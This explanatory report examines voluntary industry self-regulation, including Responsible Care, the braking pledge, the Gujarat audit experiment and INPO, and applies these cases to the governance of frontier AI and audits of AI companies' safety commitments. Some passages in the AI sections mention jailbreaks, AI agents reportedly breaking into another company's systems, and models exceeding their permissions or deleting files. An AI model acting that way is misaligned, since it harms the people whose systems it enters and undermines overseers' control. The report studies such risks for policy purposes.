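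Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to their different costs to the company. An explosion damages the company's own plant, with property damage averaging $26 million, and exposes the company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Much of accident prevention is cheap because it consists of managers attending to safety. Responsible Care encouraged this by making chief executives sign safety reports and face questions from their peers at quarterly meetings. Cutting pollution, however, often means buying new equipment or redesigning a process. Several of the chemicals in the data were unregulated, so a company that released less of them spent money and got little back.

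The contrast could also be partly due to the methods, because the two studies used different models and different outside causes. But the explanation is consistent with the theory of the pump and the emergency valve, in which an owner repairs what would otherwise cost it money. On that theory, a voluntary programme can remind companies of precautions that already suit them, but it is much harder for it to get them to take precautions that mainly protect the neighbours.

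### What outside certification added

Critics of Responsible Care had long complained that nobody checked it. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how campaigners telephoned 192 participating plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about safety and environmental policies that the programme required plants to make public. Of the 58 per cent that responded, only 17 per cent, or about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced a peer review, but the review did not look for breaches of the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants could or would give the information.

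From 2005 the association made every member obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor and renew it every three years. King and Lenox had hoped for this reform. On a Tuck School of Business web page, King cites a government report according to which their research played a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

Two later studies did not find this benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. The accident study could have missed a modest improvement because serious accidents are rare, but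 this is a weaker explanation for the emissions result, since emissions are reported every year. A preliminary draft of the emissions study with the same title (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) had reported a significant fall in members' emissions after certification, but the published version did not.

One likely reason for the lack of a clear effect is that certification does not require a company to reach a particular level of emissions. According to the 2013 draft, the certificate confirms only that the company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. A plant could therefore pass its audit without reducing its emissions.

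The programme may also have had less to add as regulation expanded. According to the same draft, laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. Li and colleagues found no significant safety advantage for members between 1995 and 2010, and suggest that non-members may have caught up.

The association still presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24 per cent fall since 2017 in its members' most serious class of process accidents, and more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004. The fall may well be real, but the figures come from the members and include no comparison with other companies, so they have the same weakness as the figures showing falling emissions in the 1990s.

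Responsible Care did partly repair the chemical industry's reputation, as its founders wanted. Barnett and King found that after Bhopal an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more than before, and that this effect shrank once the programme existed. If companies police one another because they fear that a competitor's disgrace will damage them too, a programme that limits that damage without reducing pollution also weakens their reason to do better. King and Lenox had warned that a common badge could act as a "smoke screen" that keeps outsiders from telling good companies from bad.

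### A pledge that carmakers kept

Automatic emergency braking uses a car's sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99 per cent of the American market promised to fit it to virtually all their new cars and light trucks by September 2022. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. NHTSA expected the pledge to make the equipment standard three years sooner than a rule could have.

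The carmakers kept their commitment. Ten had reached the target by the end of 2020, well ahead of time, and in December 2023 the Insurance Institute reported that all twenty had fitted the system to at least 95 per cent of the light vehicles they built in the year after the deadline.

Several things made this promise easier to keep than the pollution code. It set a numerical target and a deadline, and anyone could count the cars that had the equipment. NHTSA published each company's progress every year, so an industry average could not conceal a company that fell behind. The equipment protected the people who paid for it, and the Insurance Institute already rewarded it in the safety ratings that carmakers quote in their advertisements. All the main competitors made the same promise at once, so none of them had to worry that a rival would undercut it by leaving the equipment out.

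A mandate was also a realistic alternative, since consumer groups had petitioned NHTSA to impose one two months before the pledge. The pledge's own effect is hard to determine because the technology was already spreading and there was no group of carmakers outside the pledge for comparison. Companies may have promised roughly what they already planned to do. Even so, this is one of the few cases in this debate in which companies adopted a precaution without a legal duty, kept to it for years and let outsiders check.

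The government still imposed a mandate because the pledge required so little. A car could qualify by slowing modestly in tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour, and the system did not have to recognise pedestrians. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a binding standard. NHTSA's rule, issued in April 2024, requires new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

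The carmakers' main trade group asked a court in January 2025 to overturn the rule, arguing that available technology could not meet it. That may be partly true, since a system that brakes hard enough to avoid every collision may also brake when nothing is there. But the dispute resembles the one over radioactive releases in 1971, when utilities that easily met a loose limit objected to a strict one. The pledge is good evidence that companies will keep a promise they can afford, but it doesn't show that they would have promised to meet the 2024 standard.

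### Oil companies and the INPO model

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey of the rig's crew from a few weeks before the explosion, in which about 46 per cent thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

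President Obama appointed a commission to investigate, and it considered whether the oil industry should have its own INPO. That August, *Claims Journal*, an insurance trade publication, reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to be "in addition to strong federal regulation". Michael Morris, who ran a utility that belonged to INPO, argued that such a body would have spread the lessons about well pressure "long before" the accident.

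In its final report of January 2011, the commission asked the industry to create a safety institute that would set demanding standards, audit its members and be independent of the industry's lobbyists. The American Petroleum Institute (API) both writes the industry's technical standards and represents it in Washington. The commission called it "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" and wanted the new body kept separate from it.

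Two months later the API founded the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation, although the commission had warned against making the API the parent of such a body. It placed the Center with its standards work rather than with its lobbyists. The Center collects incident reports, shares lessons and sets the rules for auditing companies' safety management systems. Commercial firms carry out the audits. The Center has no equivalent of INPO's inspection teams and ratings.

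The Center's work became part of a federal mandate within a few years, much as INPO's training accreditation had. After the spill, federal regulators made offshore operators adopt safety management systems based on a document that the API had written as voluntary guidance. In 2013 they also required audits by accredited outside firms, and they later recognised the Center as the body that accredits those firms.

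It is hard to establish whether the Center has made drilling safer, because federal rules became stricter at the same time and blowouts are rare. Its design shows how much an industry can change a proposal while appearing to accept it. The commission had asked for an independent inspector, but the API built a body that accredits auditors and answers to the API.

### Changing who pays the auditor

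Responsible Care's certificate and the offshore audits both depend on honest and thorough outside auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what makes auditors honest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

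Since 1996 a court order had required such plants to send the regulator an annual audit of their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and cut off water and electricity to plants that filed none. About 30 per cent of the plants still filed nothing, and nobody believed the reports from the rest. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but properly measuring the pollution at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

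The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace the auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
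- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the readings that the researchers re-checked were false passes, in which the auditor reported pollution below the legal limit when it was above. Auditors put many of these readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people.

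The plants also became cleaner. When the researchers took their own measurements about six months after the last audit, pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If pollution readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants improved most. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

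The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have taken the higher fee and kept making up numbers, unless he feared the unannounced re-check.

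Duflo and colleagues warn that other industries and countries may differ. But the conflict of interest is very common. They note that companies usually choose and pay the auditors who certify them under ISO 14001, the international environmental standard on which Responsible Care modelled its certificate. An AI developer that hires its own auditor would create the same conflict of interest. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it is hard to judge how reliable a third-party audit is without knowing who can dismiss the auditor and whether anyone repeats the measurements.

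### Inspections by lottery

Government inspectors usually visit the workplaces that worry them most, so inspected workplaces often have worse records than others, and a simple comparison would make inspections look harmful. California's workplace safety agency happened to avoid this problem by choosing which workplaces to inspect at random in some dangerous industries. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this random selection in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). They matched 409 workplaces inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not.

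The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26 per cent. Levine, Toffel and Johnson took these figures from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' safety logs. This was sensible because an inspection may lead employers to keep their logs more honestly, as closer monitoring did at French nuclear plants. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to go out of business.

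Both groups were subject to the same safety laws throughout, so the study measures the effect of inspections beyond that of the laws themselves. The uninspected employers had failed to prevent some injuries even though doing so would apparently have cost little. Like the reactor owners who needed INPO to show them how to run their plants without interruption, these employers had not simply weighed the costs and benefits correctly and decided to accept the danger.

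*A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989), an older study that did not use a lottery, reached a similar conclusion. It examined 6,842 American factories from 1979 to 1985 and predicted that a 10 per cent increase in inspections that ended in a penalty would reduce accidents by 2 per cent. Neither study deals with disasters. An inspector can notice a missing guard on a saw much more easily than a slowly corroding reactor vessel, so the California result may not carry over to hazards that nobody at the site has recognised.

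### What separates the programmes that changed conduct

| Programme | Who checked | What a firm risked by falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution | The firm itself, then an accredited auditor | Expulsion, in theory | No improvement over non-members in the published studies |
| Responsible Care, accidents | The same | Damage to its own plant, lawsuits, higher premiums | Probably fewer accidents in the early years |
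| Automatic braking pledge | The regulator and the insurers' institute, in public | Bad publicity and an earlier mandate | All twenty firms met the target |
| Gujarat audits, new system | A randomly assigned auditor whose work others repeated | Fines or closure by the regulator | Honest reports and less pollution |
| California inspections | A state inspector | Fines | 9.4 per cent fewer injuries |

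The cost of compliance explains much of this table. In the two voluntary successes, braking and early accident prevention, a firm or its customers got much of the benefit. Cutting toxic emissions mainly helps strangers, and the published studies found no benefit from the voluntary programme. The Gujarat plants, however, cut their pollution when a regulator with real penalties began to receive accurate reports.

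The prospect of a law helps persuade companies to make promises. Chemical companies in the late 1980s and carmakers in 2016 both faced that prospect, but only the carmakers promised something that outsiders could count. A company that wants to avoid a law needs to satisfy the legislators who might write it, and if they cannot measure the result, a convincing programme on paper may be enough.

Outside audits made a large difference in Gujarat, but the published studies of Responsible Care found that they had no significant effect there. The Gujarat auditors measured the pollution itself, could not lose the client for reporting it, and sent their results to a regulator that could shut the plant. Responsible Care's auditors looked at management systems and reported within a programme that had never expelled a member. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of audit quality from the effect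 of the regulator's power, because no experiment here tested honest, well-paid auditors in an industry that had no regulator to read their reports.

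## Analogy: which conditions in nuclear power also hold for AI

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a body to set safety standards for the AI industry. American reactor operators founded INPO in 1979 for a similar purpose, and several writers have proposed it as a model for AI. Whether the model would work depends on how far the conditions that made INPO effective also hold for AI.

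Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power for lessons for **frontier developers**, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They think industry bodies have been key to improving safety in both industries. Using regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories, they drew four lessons from each industry and turned them into five recommendations for industry bodies and two for national regulators. They argue that a voluntary body can reduce the risks of AI by using the expertise and money that frontier developers already have, without burdening the companies excessively.

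Two successful cases can show how a good industry body works, but not how often such bodies succeed. Responsible Care's members also had expertise, but they did not cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. Airlines and reactor operators need government licences, so neither case shows what an industry body could do alone. Most utilities in INPO's early years had their regions to themselves, whereas airlines compete for the same passengers, so aviation is still useful as evidence that competition doesn't make cooperation on safety impossible.

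### Proposals for an AI counterpart to INPO

David Victor argues for an AI version of INPO in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). Victor is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and sits on INPO's advisory board. He says regulation has two functions: learning about new risks and helping firms avoid them, and imposing binding rules with penalties. INPO does the first. Victor thinks that AI executives who call for regulation mostly want something like INPO, but that some companies and the Trump administration fear the second function so much that they oppose both. He would start with a few big firms working in the United States and expand from there.

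INPO has 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier. Victor doubts that AI companies would lend their key engineers, because the companies would be afraid of losing the engineers or trade secrets. He would instead pay well to hire engineers who worry about AI safety. These inspectors would be more independent, but they would gradually lose touch with the newest models. They also would not take good ideas from one company back to a job at another, as INPO's borrowed engineers do.

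The three companies' plan has a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* traces the idea to a proposal in July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He wanted an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. Federal law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without a similar law would be much weaker.

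Not every company wants such a body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. The cost of testing would also favour those competitors. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $200 million. Senator Bernie Sanders also objected, saying that the world needs binding international rules instead of the industry's voluntary standards.

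### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, five days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted at the time that three of the seven (Amazon, Meta and Inflection) were missing from the Forum. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders promised a charter, an executive board and a working group to run it. Amazon and Meta later joined, bringing the Forum to six members, but xAI and the Chinese developers are not among them.

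In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
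- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack

A member that receives such information may use it only for listed safety purposes, such as improving its safeguards or tests. These limits are meant to protect trade secrets and prevent antitrust violations. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gives no examples that an outsider could check.

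This part of the Forum's work resembles INPO's system for circulating fault reports. It could prevent a failure like the one before Three Mile Island, when the supplier never passed on an internal warning about stuck valves. But the Forum does not describe any equivalent of INPO's inspections or ratings. When INPO's inspectors find a serious gap at a plant, they document it and its causes and work with the plant to close it (Gallier). The Forum's members choose what to share within the agreed categories.

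The Forum also argues that sharing information with it should not trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator, because companies would share less if it did. INPO uses much the same argument to defend the secrecy of its ratings. The argument is reasonable for minor faults, but without a duty to report, the public may not hear about a weakness that all six Forum members know about.

*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests why outside checking matters. It rates how well various mechanisms for governing AI models in use would work under four arrangements, and self-regulation comes out weakest. Self-regulation is the only arrangement that blocks any of the mechanisms, and the three it blocks all need a trusted outsider to certify a company's claims about its system. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes independent certifiers. The paper accepts that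 an industry body with independent auditors might do better, so the result supports building a stronger body than the Forum but doesn't show that the industry couldn't build one.

### Competition and shared fate

The table compares seven conditions that may have helped INPO succeed with the situation of American frontier developers.

| Condition | American reactors after 1979 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
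|---|---|---|
| Firms do not compete for customers | Mostly true | False |
| Shared fate | Strong | Likely, but no disaster has tested it |
| A regulator that can stop the activity | The NRC | No licensing, though the government has suspended a model |
| Insurers who care about safety | A mutual insurer that requires INPO membership | Cover for small and medium product failures |
| Agreed measures of performance | Shutdowns, output, workers' radiation doses | Some for everyday reliability, few for serious dangers |
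| A known physical hazard | Damage to the core and release of radiation | Experts disagree about what the main danger is |
| A founding accident | Three Mile Island | Serious incidents, but perhaps not serious enough |

Competition makes precautions more expensive. Suppose a product earns $100 million a month, and its owner withdraws it for a month to fix a fault. A utility with a regional monopoly loses $100 million but keeps its customers. If a fifth of an AI developer's customers switch to a rival and stay away for two years after the product returns, the developer loses $580 million. An industry body would need to threaten a much larger penalty to make the developer withdraw its product than to make the utility do so.

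Trout (2025) adds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that many AI companies are start-ups that spend far more than they earn and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. Their managers probably worry more about falling behind than about a rare accident. The airlines' experience is some reason for optimism, but airlines are under less pressure to keep up, because they don't usually go out of business when a competitor introduces a better aeroplane a month before them.

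Shared fate probably applies to AI, at least for disasters. Just Security reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power by 1984, five years after Three Mile Island, and predicts that a major AI incident would cause a similar backlash. According to Trout, a company can have its own reputation for everyday reliability because customers can compare how often different models make ordinary mistakes. They have no such way to compare the chances of a catastrophe, so one company's catastrophe would damage the others too.

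However, companies with a shared reputation also have a reason to hide one another's faults. Trout describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to emerge. While the industry was building INPO, other reactor owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* also calls the AI companies hostages of one another and recommends that they regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. But it partly describes a different problem, closer to the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which one reckless company makes the others feel they have to follow. Reactor owners feared that another owner's carelessness would ruin them, but they did not have to become careless themselves to keep up.

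### Regulators and insurers

Trout cites research according to which the permanent threat of stricter regulation was crucial to INPO's success. American AI developers face a weaker threat, because they don't need a licence to train or release a model, and an occasional order is less of a threat than the NRC's control over every reactor's licence. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government can no longer intervene credibly, whoever is president, though the order that made Anthropic suspend a model suggests that this is too strong.

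The nuclear industry could lose this condition too. In February 2026, a roundtable at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy discussed how recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence. Its summary suggests that INPO could speak publicly in favour of a strong regulator, as INPO's president did the next month.

Insurers give INPO some of its influence. According to Trout, a utility must belong to INPO to be insured by NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer. Established insurers, such as Munich Re and Chubb, and several start-ups have begun to sell policies for AI, but these cover only small and medium-sized failures of AI products.

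Trout proposes that the government require the biggest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care how its competitors behaved. The mutual could inspect its members, set conditions for cover and pay for safety research that no single company would fund. A government mandate could also protect the mutual from antitrust lawsuits. Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear without a mandate. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his article.

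The nuclear record gives Trout's proposal only modest support. He acknowledges that reactor operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, though from an ordinary insurer instead of a mutual, and the accident happened anyway. Requiring insurance might still help by creating a body with money and the right to inspect the companies. But Peach Bottom kept running even though the mutual could see its rating, which suggests that someone other than the insurer would need the power to stop the companies.

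### Measures, hazards and a founding accident

Reactor operators could compare their plants by shutdowns, output and radiation doses. AI developers have no such agreed measures for serious dangers. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in September 2026 that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, which is a problem for companies that want to agree on a slower pace. The Frontier Model Forum has since published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, but advised against relying on it yet (Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). To save time, Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for methods that nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine have in common.

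This condition may be easier to meet than it looks. Nuclear engineers never agreed on the chance of a meltdown, so INPO counted warning signs instead. A similar body for AI could count how often a model exceeds its permissions in tests, or how many days a company takes to fix a reported jailbreak. But these figures would be useful only if they were related to the disasters people fear, which nobody has shown yet.

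The disagreement over what the hazard is will be harder to overcome. Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote in September that AI "has the potential to kill us all". CNA reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia called such predictions irresponsible the same day. Nuclear engineers argued about probabilities too, but they agreed that an overheated core was dangerous and that certain pumps and valves kept it cool, so an inspector knew roughly where to look. Victor warns in the Los Angeles Times that an inspection by someone without that knowledge may do more harm than no inspection. However, Three Mile Island showed that the nuclear industry's knowledge was less complete than its inspectors thought.

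Observers also disagree about whether AI has had an accident that could lead the industry to regulate itself. Jasmine Sun, another guest on ChinaTalk, describes a "phase shift" in public attitudes after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Victor thinks no incident so far is bad enough to inspire a serious self-regulatory system. He doesn't recommend waiting for such an incident, because more companies may have reached the frontier by then, and a larger group will find it harder to agree.

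Chatham House (2026) argues that lasting systems of governance rarely come from foresight alone. Its examples include the international nuclear safety norms that followed Chernobyl, the banking rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis, and the stronger national cyber agencies that followed the 2017 WannaCry attack. The examples are real, but they leave out disasters that changed little. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, for example, the oil industry did not create the independent inspector that the president's commission asked for.

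Three Mile Island was also unusual in that it frightened the whole industry but released little radiation. There is no reason to expect the first major AI accident to cause as much fear while doing so little harm.

### What carries over from Chernobyl

Of the conditions in nuclear power, production pressure applies most easily to AI. At Chernobyl it came from the state plan, while at AI developers it comes from investors and competitors. In both cases it gives people a reason to keep to a schedule when something has gone wrong.

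AI developers also operate systems with known defects. The Forum's members share jailbreaks because their models have exploitable weaknesses, and no developer claims to have removed them all. Every complicated machine has some known faults, so this alone doesn't make AI developers like the Soviet designers. The Soviet institutes measured a fault in the control rods, suspected it might be dangerous and did not calculate how dangerous. An AI company would repeat that mistake if its staff saw a model behave alarmingly in a test and the company released it before anyone understood why.

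The Soviet regulator belonged to the state authorities that built and ran the reactors, and overseers of AI could end up with similar ties. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Victor thinks this would help companies understand the risks, but that the evaluators would lack INPO's independence. A standards body funded by the industry could also lack independence. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly when the plants could not choose or dismiss them and a central fund paid their fees, which suggests a partial remedy.

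AI developers do not have the state monopoly that kept the RBMK's designers from losing customers to a safer reactor. A developer whose model keeps deleting customers' files will lose business. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to fix defects that customers notice, although it also adds to the production pressure.

The secrecy around Soviet reactors is only partly matched in AI. Nobody in the West could examine an RBMK before 1986, while any researcher can test a publicly released AI model and publish the results. Employees can also resign and say what worries them. But a company can keep its unreleased models, training methods and internal test results confidential, which are what an inspector would most need to see before a release. INSAG faced a similar difficulty in 1986, when it had to judge the Chernobyl accident from what the Soviet delegation chose to present.

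### Too alarming or not alarming enough

Some critics think the nuclear analogy makes AI look more dangerous than it is. A reactor accident does enormous harm in one place, whereas much of the harm from AI is diffuse. A model may write insecure code for thousands of programmers, or encourage the delusions of a few vulnerable users. AI is also quicker to correct, because a developer can change a model on its own servers for every user within hours, whereas the Soviet plants had to manufacture and install new control rods. On this view, inspections modelled on nuclear power would be expensive and aimed at the wrong kind of harm. RAND studied seven American systems of security rules, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, and warns that overly strict requirements for AI could limit innovation and keep out small firms. But it also thinks competition raises doubts about whether self-regulation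 is adequate.

Speed is a good argument against oversight for faults that a developer has noticed and understands. Diffuse harm is a weaker argument, because Shavell's theory implies that courts work badly when victims cannot tell who harmed them. Someone whose bank details leak through insecure code, for example, will probably never learn that a model wrote it.

Other critics think the analogy is too reassuring. A reactor stays where it was built, but anyone with a copy of a model can run it elsewhere, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. INPO's method also takes time. INPO criticised Peach Bottom for 27 months before the NRC closed the plant, and an AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period. Altman told a conference in September that accidents with new technology are unavoidable and that learning quickly from small ones might prevent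 catastrophic ones. That worked fairly well for reactors, where milder incidents usually preceded disasters, but it would not work if the first serious failure of a very capable AI were also the worst.

The danger would remain even if every developer were careful. Trout applies the "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning groups each decide independently whether to do something that could harm everyone. Suppose that each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 23 per cent, and with twenty it is 64 per cent. Developers could lower that chance by checking one another's judgements before release. The benefit of such checks is a better argument for an AI version of INPO than the fear of a shared bad reputation.

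Inspectors would know where to find frontier AI developers, because few organisations could afford the largest training runs and those runs would need very large data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI used 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2. If the trend continues, training computation could grow another 10,000-fold by 2030, and the largest runs will cost tens of billions of dollars. The paper also points out that inspectors already check compliance with the ban on chemical weapons, so people know how to inspect hazards other than reactors. A frontier model is most like a reactor while its developer is still training and testing it. Once the developer releases the model for download, inspectors who find a fault can't shut it down as they could a reactor.

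## Audits of AI developers' voluntary commitments

Since 2023, AI developers have made many public promises about safety, and researchers have begun to check which ones the companies keep. Nobody inspects these companies the way INPO inspects reactors, so the researchers rely mainly on what each company chooses to publish.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the wording. The companies promised to red-team their own models, which means attacking them to find dangers, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect each model's weights, the numbers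 it learns in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other promises were to reward outsiders who report faults, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

Some of the promises are specific enough to check, such as having "a robust insider threat detection program", but it is much harder to tell whether a company has kept its promise of "protecting children". The commitments also covered less than they seemed to, because the July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The White House created no way to monitor the companies, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything.

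In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first 16 signatories promised to publish a **safety framework**, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Each would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and would agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them.

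Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by the deadline, the next summit in France in February 2025. The promise to stop is harder to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. Signatories could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

There was already reason to doubt that such promises would be easy to enforce. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute pre-release access.

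The best-known safety frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Broadly, each developer tests whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards before going further. Each developer writes and interprets its own framework, and can change it.

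The newest commitment is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which six companies agreed to have outside auditors check their safety controls.

| Promise | Who made it | Most checkable part | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, then Apple | Publish reports on models; run reward schemes for reporting faults | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 organisations at first | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Nobody, though the public can look for the document |
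| Safety frameworks | Individual developers | Run stated tests and respond to the results | Mostly the developer itself |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Hire an outside auditor | The auditor, who reports to the company's board |

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. They answered them from documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each company on every question. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement.

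OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent. The average was 53 per cent, and no other company scored above it. Apple came last with 13 per cent.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September. These differences do not show that joining the Forum or signing early made companies more careful. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better. They scored each company only once, so unlike the research on Responsible Care, their study cannot show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour.

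Scores varied as much between promises as between companies. The right-hand column of this table averages the study's scores for the six Forum members, which all develop their own large models.

| Type of promise | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | 81% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% |
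| Share information about risks | 53% | 83% |
| Red-team models | 35% | 67% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% | 75% |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 44% |

The top score, for labelling, is inflated because companies that made no sound or image models received full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other promise.

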